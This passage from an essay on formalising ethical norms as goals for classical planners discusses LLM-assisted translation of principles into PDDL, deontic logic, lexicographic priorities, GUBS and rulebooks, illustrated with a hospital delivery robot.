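A language model can now help turn such words into rules. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) describe a prototype in which a person and a language model together turn a principle, such as beneficence or privacy, into input for a classical planner. They point out that the same principle can call for different actions in different situations. Taking an unauthorised shortcut may be justified if a car's passenger urgently needs a doctor, but not on a leisure trip.

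The system has four pages, which the user works through in order:

1. The user uploads the planning task in PDDL, describes the initial state and any assumptions, and names the principles that should apply.
2. The language model proposes rules in ordinary language and explains why each one follows from the principle. Every rule has ethical features, such as dishonesty, which count for or against an action. The user can add, change or delete rules, and gives each feature a significance from 1 to 5.
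3. The language model translates the rules into an extended version of PDDL, and the user checks the code. A conventional program then turns it into standard PDDL with action costs.
4. A classical planner, Fast Downward, produces one plan with the rules and one without them, and the user sees the two side by side.

For "respect for patients", the language model might propose that the robot should not enter a room without knocking, and list intrusion as a negative feature. A nurse could raise the significance of intrusion from 2 to 4. If the planner used these numbers directly as costs, the robot would then knock whenever knocking cost less than 4. Preferences among such features fit the methods that planners already use. The earlier paper *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) shows how to translate its own version of ethical rules into soft goals in PDDL.

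The comparison at the end is useful because it shows the user how a rule changes the robot's behaviour. A rule that looks sensible on the second page may send the robot on a long detour. However, the user has to read PDDL, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge their intended users are unlikely to know. A nurse who can judge the rules well may have to trust someone else to check the code.

Zhong and colleagues report no trial with users, but they give two results for the method behind the prototype, using a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of sentence similarity, and the model generated code successfully 82.2 per cent of the time. They call these results promising but not exceptional. The similarity score is also weak evidence about ethics, because sentences about the same subject can score high even when they disagree. "Wake the patient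 before handing over the medicine" and "Don't wake the patient before handing over the medicine" differ by one word but give opposite instructions. So the quality of the rules depends largely on the person who reviews them.

### Translating clear instructions

Language models also make mistakes when the instructions are clear. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added a constraint to familiar planning problems from two domains, one where a robot arm rearranges blocks and one where an agent searches a house for a coin. Three trained annotators wrote 100 constraints for each domain, averaging about 16 words. A constraint could change the initial state or the goal, or restrict the actions or states along the way. Examples are "Do not stack block1 on top of block2" and "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately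 after".

The language models either wrote a plan directly or translated the problem into a formal language such as PDDL, and a conventional program then looked for a plan. Another program checked the plan against a correct PDDL version that the researchers had prepared. Of the models in the study, Gemini-3-Flash generally did best. The percentage of problems for which it produced a correct plan was:

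| Problems and method | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, direct plan | 98 | 59 |
| Blocks, PDDL in one go | 97 | 60 |
| Blocks, PDDL first without the constraint, then edited to add it, with corrections | 97 | 76 |
| Coin search, PDDL in one go | 90 | 52 |
| 50 blocks, PDDL in one go | 72 | 29 |
| Blocks with nonsense names, PDDL in one go | 100 | 31 |

Most other models also did much worse with constraints. On the ordinary block problems, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69 to 40 per cent when it wrote PDDL in one go, and DeepSeek-V3 from 39 to 11. Even with version 3 of PDDL, which has trajectory operators, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 95 to 58 per cent. Once the models had corrected their syntax, most remaining errors were of meaning, such as leaving out a predicate that the constraint needed.

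The nonsense names would make no difference to a classical planner. The language model could still write correct PDDL for the basic problem with them, but when a constraint was added, its success rate was about half what it was with ordinary names. It seems to rely on familiar names when it has to work out how a new rule changes the actions.

These are errors of translation, and the researchers could count them because they could write down what each constraint meant. For "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", they added a fact that forbids this combination and made the absence of that fact a precondition of stacking. Huang and colleagues note that there is no unique way to formulate a constraint. Different versions do no harm if they allow the same plans. The researchers also checked 20 samples for wrong code that happened to produce a correct plan, and found none. The models they used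 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

### Errors and choices

Ambiguous instructions are a different case. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an interface must "have standard menu buttons for navigation". This could mean, among other things, that the interface must have buttons and all of them must be standard, or only that any buttons it has must be standard. A translator that picks the wrong reading has made a mistake, but it can't discover this from the sentence alone. It has to ask the customer, who presumably knows which reading was meant.

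When the hospital tells the robot to phone if a delivery is "unreasonably late", asking what that means may not help, because the person who wrote the instruction probably had no exact limit in mind. Translating the phrase as "more than 3 minutes late" or "more than 5 hours late" is wrong, but limits of 25, 30 and 35 minutes may all be acceptable, even though some deliveries would count as unreasonably late under one and not another. Choosing one of these limits changes the instruction by making it more precise. A better language model would avoid the absurd limits, but it couldn't find the correct one among the rest because no single limit is correct.

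People disagree even about which translations of "respectful" are acceptable. If the language model produces a rule that the robot should knock, and the nurse thinks the robot shouldn't make the delivery at all, the disagreement may not come from a misunderstanding of the word. Giving the rule a significance of 3 doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the nurse objects to the rule itself.

The three kinds of case also call for different tests. For stacking blocks, researchers can compare a translation with a correct version, as Huang and colleagues did. For a late delivery, they could check whether the limit falls within the range that nurses would accept. For respect, they would learn more by showing the rule and the plan it produces to people who disagree about respect, and recording what each person objects to. Comparing the rule with one reference answer would count every other view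 of respect as an error.

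## Whether every norm can be rewritten as a goal

Once the hospital decides that a delivery is unreasonably late after 30 minutes, the modeller can record the delay and put the limit into the goal condition. A defender of classical goals could say the same is true of norms in general. People may have to argue about what a rule means, but once they make it definite, a modeller can always turn it into a condition that the final state either meets or doesn't.

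### The translation argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A definite norm divides the robot's possible courses of action into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
2. The modeller can add facts to the state that record everything about the past that matters to this division.
3. The last of these enlarged states therefore shows whether the course of action was acceptable.
4. A condition on the last state is a classical goal, so the modeller can rewrite the norm as one.

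The fact "kept", which becomes false when the robot enters the isolation room, is one such record. Automata provide similar records for rules written in temporal logic. A crude method seems to work for any rule. The modeller makes the state record every action taken so far and counts the goal as fulfilled exactly when the recorded course of action is acceptable.

The last two steps follow from the first two. An opponent therefore has to show either that some norms don't divide courses of action in this way, or that the state can't record enough. Permissions are an easy exception, since the robot can neither fulfil nor violate them. The defender can reply that a permission only limits what other norms forbid, and that the argument is about those norms.

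### How much the state has to record

Recording the whole history in the state is rarely practical. After each trip in the delivery task, the robot has two other places to go, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of 20 trips, even without counting the handovers. A planner normally saves work by treating two routes to the same state alike, but it can't do this if the state contains the whole history, because no two routes then lead to the same state.

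A summary of the history is often enough, because two histories can share a record if every possible continuation would get the same verdict after either of them. That is why four records were enough for the rule that no ward may ever be more than one delivery ahead.

Suppose the rule is that both wards must have had equally many deliveries by the end. Three more deliveries to ward B satisfy the rule if ward A is three ahead, but not if A is four ahead. The planner therefore needs a different record for each possible lead. With at most 100 deliveries, the difference lies between −100 and 100, which makes 201 values, and eight extra facts can distinguish them. Without a limit, there are infinitely many values, so no finite list of facts is enough.

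The state can record enough whenever there is a limit on how long the robot works. Without a limit, it can record enough for many rules but not all.

### What the robot could have done

Suppose the hospital tells the robot to serve as many wards as it can. On a normal morning, only courses of action that serve both wards are acceptable, so the goal is {served(A), served(B)}. When every route to B is closed, serving A alone is acceptable, so the goal has to be {served(A)}. Neither goal is right on both mornings, because no plan achieves the first when the routes are closed, and the second lets the robot ignore ward B when they are open.

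A better record of the past doesn't help, because a robot that serves only A may do exactly the same things on both mornings. The difference is in what else it could have done. The modeller could add a fact open(B), which is true if there is a route to B, and use the goal

served(A) ∧ (served(B) ∨ ¬open(B)).

This handles closed routes but not a flat battery or a missing key. To cover every obstacle, the model would need the fact "the robot could have served both wards", and checking that is itself a planning task.

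Lindner and colleagues' utilitarian principle raises the same difficulty. It also compares a plan with its alternatives, which is why checking it is as hard as planning.

The defender is still right that on any given morning, some goal accepts exactly the acceptable courses of action, because the alternatives that morning are fixed. But it doesn't follow that the same goal is right every morning. To write each morning's goal, someone has to work out what the robot can achieve that morning, which is the work the hospital wanted the planner to do.

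### A single goal: no violation

If the modeller can translate each norm into a goal separately, it seems simpler to combine them into one. Breaching any norm makes the fact *violation* true, and the robot's only goal is to keep it false.

The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed a counterpart of this in *A reduction of deontic logic to alethic modal logic* (1958). He wanted to define obligation in terms of necessity and possibility. According to Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, Anderson's definition makes an act obligatory if omitting it entails a penalty, and forbidden if doing it does. Write *v* for "there has been a violation" and □ for "necessarily". Then

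O*p* = □(¬*p* → *v*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes a practically equivalent version by Stig Kanger, which starts from "all normative demands are met" instead of a penalty. Something is then permitted if it is compatible with meeting all the demands.

For a planner, we can read "necessarily" as "on every course of action still open to the robot". The definitions then match the single goal closely:

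| Status of an act | Definition | With the goal "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | omitting it necessarily brings a violation | every plan includes it |
| Forbidden | doing it necessarily brings a violation | no plan includes it |
| Permitted | the robot can do it without a violation | at least one plan includes it |

Permissions therefore have a place after all, as claims about the whole set of plans.

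The definitions also need the assumption that the robot can avoid a violation. If every course of action open to it involves some violation, then omitting any act involves one too, so every act is obligatory, as happens in standard deontic logic when there are no ideal worlds. Every act is also forbidden, and none is permitted.

Anderson's axiom avoids this result by excluding such situations, but they do occur. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry discusses someone who has promised Jones to meet him now and promised Smith not to meet Jones. A planner given goals that conflict in this way reports that there is no plan. That is more sensible than the conclusion that everything is obligatory, but it is no more useful to a ward waiting for a call.

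Past violations cause the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "all demands are met" includes past demands, the only relevant worlds are those where nobody has ever violated a norm. A parent may have a duty to lock the front door at night, but would have no such duty in a world where nobody had ever stolen anything. Likewise, once the robot has entered the isolation room, *violation* stays true even if the robot washes afterwards.

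One repair is to use a separate fact for each norm. If every route to ward B is closed, the robot can't avoid violating its duty to serve the ward, but it can avoid violating its duty to phone. Relative to the fact for the duty to phone, phoning is obligatory and staying silent is forbidden. This handles cases like Chisholm's puzzle, but the planner now has several goals and needs a way to choose which to give up when it can't meet them all.

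### A measure as a chain of goals

The defender can also try to deal with degrees by using several goals. In the net-benefit version of the delivery task, the four possible results were worth 8, 7, 0 and −2 after costs. Three yes-or-no tests are enough to put them in order:

| Served | Net benefit | At least 0? | At least 7? | At least 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| A and B | 7 | yes | yes | no |
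| Neither | 0 | yes | no | no |
| B only | −2 | no | no | no |

Each test could be a classical goal if the state recorded the cost so far. A planner can first look for a plan worth at least 0, then at least 7, then at least 8, and keep the last plan it finds. If ward A is closed, the planner finds no plan that passes the last two tests, so the robot stays at the store.

The chain of tests therefore ranks the results in the same order as the measure. But the planner's instruction is now to reach the highest level it can, and whether a plan does that depends on what other plans exist. Someone who already knew that 8 was the highest reachable value could use "at least 8" as a single goal, but the planner would have no lower goal to fall back on if ward A closed.

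Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) study choices of this kind in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*. A person goes through a checklist of properties in a fixed order, and at each one discards the options that lack it, unless all the remaining options do. Psychologists had contrasted such simple procedures with maximising a preference. Mandler and colleagues prove that anyone who chooses by checklist chooses as if from a ranking of all the options, and that for any ranking with finitely many levels, some checklist produces the same choices.

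The list can be surprisingly short. For the four results above, two properties are enough:

1. The net benefit is 8 or 7.
2. The net benefit is 8 or 0.

If all four results are available, the first property narrows them to 8 and 7, and the second leaves 8. If only 0 and −2 are available, neither has the first property, so both remain, and the second property leaves 0. With *k* properties, a list can distinguish 2ᵏ levels, so 20 properties are enough for a million. A planner could use such a list by solving one yes-or-no planning task for each property and adding the property to the goal whenever it found a plan.

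But nobody at the hospital wants the net benefit to be "8 or 0". The property makes sense only as a step in the procedure. Mandler and colleagues note that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use, because it can group options that nobody thinks of as belonging together.

If the measure can take any value on a continuous scale, the chain needs infinitely many tests. One test for each fraction is enough, because a fraction lies between any two different numbers. Working through the chain still identifies the best option in any finite set after finitely many steps.

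### Strict priorities and large weights

A hospital may want some norms to take strict priority over others, like the values in Grandi and colleagues' priority levels. Suppose the robot must above all stay out of the isolation room, then serve ward B, then avoid waking anyone. When norms are yes-or-no, adding up suitably chosen worths produces the same choices as this strict order. For example, if the three norms are worth 9, 3 and 1, a plan that satisfies only the first scores 9, while a plan that satisfies only the other two scores 4. Mandler and colleagues use weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on in their proof, because each weight is larger than the sum of all later ones, however long the list is.

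Weights also work for quantities that have an upper limit. The hospital, for example, can set the penalty for leaving out a ward above any possible saving in travel. But a penalty that is high enough in one building may be too low in another. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove a similar result for planning under uncertainty. However large the penalty for giving up on a goal, in some task a planner that minimises expected cost will accept a lower chance of success to save money. As with "serve as many wards as you can", a high enough penalty exists for each task, but no single penalty is high enough for every task.

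When quantities are continuous, weights can fail to represent a planner's preferences even for a single task. The classic source for this result is Debreu (1954), *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*. Suppose the hospital wants to minimise patients' exposure to infection and considers speed only when two plans involve exactly the same exposure. Exposure can take any value between 0 and 1, and each value has a fast plan and a slow plan.

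Now try to give every plan a number, with higher numbers for better plans:

1. At each level of exposure, the fast plan must get a higher number than the slow one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
2. Gaps for different levels can't overlap, because both plans at the lower exposure must rank above both plans at the higher exposure.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of exposure has a fraction of its own.
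4. This is impossible, because mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a single list, while no list contains every value between 0 and 1.

No single numerical scale can therefore represent this priority, whatever weights the hospital chooses. Mandler and colleagues show that every choice made with an ordinary checklist maximises some numerical scale, so such a checklist can't represent the priority either.

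In practice, the hospital can round its measurements of exposure and speed. If each has 1,000 levels, giving a step of exposure 1,000 times the weight of a step of speed restores the priority. Unlike the original rule, this treats exposures within the same step as equal, but no sensor can distinguish exposures that are close enough together. A more serious objection is that the original rule may not be worth wanting, since it would make every patient wait for hours to avoid an immeasurably small increase in exposure.

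### Trading the chance of success against cost

Strict priority leads to similar results when success is uncertain. In Freire and Delgado's main example, someone wants to cross a river. They can walk 10,000 metres to a completely safe bridge, or swim across sooner and risk being swept over a waterfall. The risk falls the further they walk before swimming. A planner that puts the probability of success first and considers cost only to break ties will always go to the bridge, even if swimming just before it would be almost as safe. Freire and Delgado prove that such a planner may accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of success.

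Their alternative, GUBS, gives each outcome the utility

*U* = *u*(cost) + *K* if the goal is reached, and *U* = *u*(cost) if it isn't.

The function *u* falls as the cost rises but stays between two fixed bounds. If *K* is greater than the difference between them, every outcome that reaches the goal is better than every outcome that doesn't, whatever they cost. Unlike the penalty, *K* can be the same in every task, because *u* maps all costs into the same range.

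The planner can still accept a slightly lower probability of success for a much lower cost. Suppose one way of reaching ward B has a 90 per cent chance of success and costs 1,000, and another has an 89 per cent chance and costs 1. Let *u* fall from 1 to 0 as in Freire and Delgado's experiments, with *u*(cost) = e^(−0.1 × cost), and suppose a failed attempt has a cost so high that its utility is 0. With *K* = 2, the first way has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the second has 0.89 × (2 + 0.9), or about 2.6, so the robot chooses the second. With *K* = 90, it chooses the first, which has an expected utility of 81, compared with about 80.9 for the second.

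No value of *K* makes the probability of success take priority over everything else in every task, because the difference between two probabilities can be arbitrarily small. This limit seems reasonable for most deliveries. The hospital can rank every successful delivery above every failure without having to accept unlimited sacrifices for a slightly better chance of success.

GUBS also needs a larger state. An extra unit of cost matters less when the robot has already accumulated a lot, so the best next action depends on the total so far. Freire and Delgado therefore add that total to each state. Their test river has 500 positions, so costs of up to 1,000 produce about 500,000 combinations of position and cost.

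### Rules that nobody has ranked

Weights and checklists both produce a complete ranking, in which one of any two options is better or the two are equal. The goals "ward A is served" and "ward B is served" left two outcomes unranked, and the people who write norms may also have no view on how some outcomes compare.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a method for specifying how self-driving cars should behave. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how far an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. They advise against a speed-limit rule that gives 0 to a car that always stays below 45 km/h and 1 to any other, because a car that has to speed for a moment would then score 1 whether or not it slowed down again. They recommend measuring the time spent above the limit instead, multiplied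 by the excess speed if that matters too.

The rules are ranked by priority, but not every pair has to be ranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. A rulebook never makes a task impossible. If every option is terrible, the car still has to choose the least terrible one, and the goal "no violation" doesn't help it choose.

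In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car approaching an obstacle has four possible paths. Not getting stuck has the highest priority and taking a short path has the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle fall between them, but these two rules are not ranked against each other.

| Path | Gets stuck | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
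| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | longer than a |
| c | no | yes | no | longer than b |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Path a is worst because it is the only one that gets stuck. Path c is better than d, since they differ only in length. But b is neither better nor worse than c or d, because b stays in the lane while c and d keep clear of the obstacle, and there is no higher rule for choosing between them.

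A single number for each path can't express this. Path c must score higher than d. If b scores the same as c, it also scores higher than d, although the rulebook doesn't rank b above d. Any other score puts b above or below c, a ranking the rulebook doesn't contain either.

Two complete rankings can together express the rulebook, one for each way of ordering the two middle rules. If staying in the lane comes first, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If keeping clear comes first, it is c, d, b, a. The rulebook contains exactly the comparisons on which both rankings agree. Each ranking can be written as a chain of yes-or-no tests, so the defender can still represent the rulebook with such tests, but needs two chains and a rule for combining them.

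A single fixed goal does worse. With all four paths available, b and c are acceptable because no other path is better than either. If another car blocks path c, then b and d are acceptable. A fixed goal must either accept d in both cases or reject it in both, so it gets one of them wrong.

Censi and colleagues see the missing comparisons as freedom for developers, who can add priorities until the planner has a complete order. They describe three changes that preserve every strict preference in the rulebook: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank (for example by a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. A new rule placed higher could reverse earlier decisions.

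This treatment suits details that nobody cares about, where the planner may pick either option. But two options may also lack a ranking because people care a great deal and can't decide, as when the robot has one dose and a patient on each ward needs it. The rulebook doesn't rank the options in either case, but in the second the hospital may want the planner to ask, or to draw lots so that both patients have a chance.

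### The right choice and the reason for it

Different norms can translate into the same goal. The hospital may close the isolation room to robots because the patient is infectious or because she needs to sleep. In both cases, the modeller adds the condition kept to the goal, and the robot goes around the room. If the patient wakes up and rings for water, a rule meant to protect her sleep no longer serves its purpose, but a rule meant to prevent the spread of infection still does. The robot can't tell from kept which rule it has been following.

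Another of Censi and colleagues' examples shows how hard this can be to notice. A car can't stop in time to avoid an obstacle, and if it swerves, it will hit an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. A rulebook that put avoiding harm to people first could easily lead to the same choice, because there are probably people in the oncoming vehicle.

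Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road, and the car can avoid her only by swerving into an empty parked car. The car would be at fault for hitting the parked car but not for hitting the pedestrian. A car with only the two rules about fault would hit the pedestrian, while a car that put avoiding harm to people first would hit the parked car. Watching the two cars avoid the oncoming vehicle would not have revealed this difference.

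The defender can answer that a translation should cover every situation, not just one. The two cars would then have different translations. But somebody has to think of the situations, and people usually do so by asking what a rule is for. A modeller who knows that the isolation rule protects the patient's sleep can work out what should happen when she rings for water, even if nobody mentioned that case when they made the rule.

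Anderson's reduction raises the same question about obligation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the reduction as clearly useful in logic, but distinguishes this from the claim that it explains what an obligation is. "All normative demands are met" already contains the idea of a demand, so using it to explain obligation seems circular. Anderson's appeal to a penalty may avoid this circularity, but only if being liable to a penalty doesn't itself mean that someone is permitted to impose it. The appeal to a penalty also fits some duties badly. The earlier version of the entry notes that many people think nobody has a right to punish failures in some imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others.

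A nurse who asks why the robot has to go to ward B would learn more from hearing that a patient there is in pain and the medicine will help than from hearing that not going would be a violation, which explains very little.
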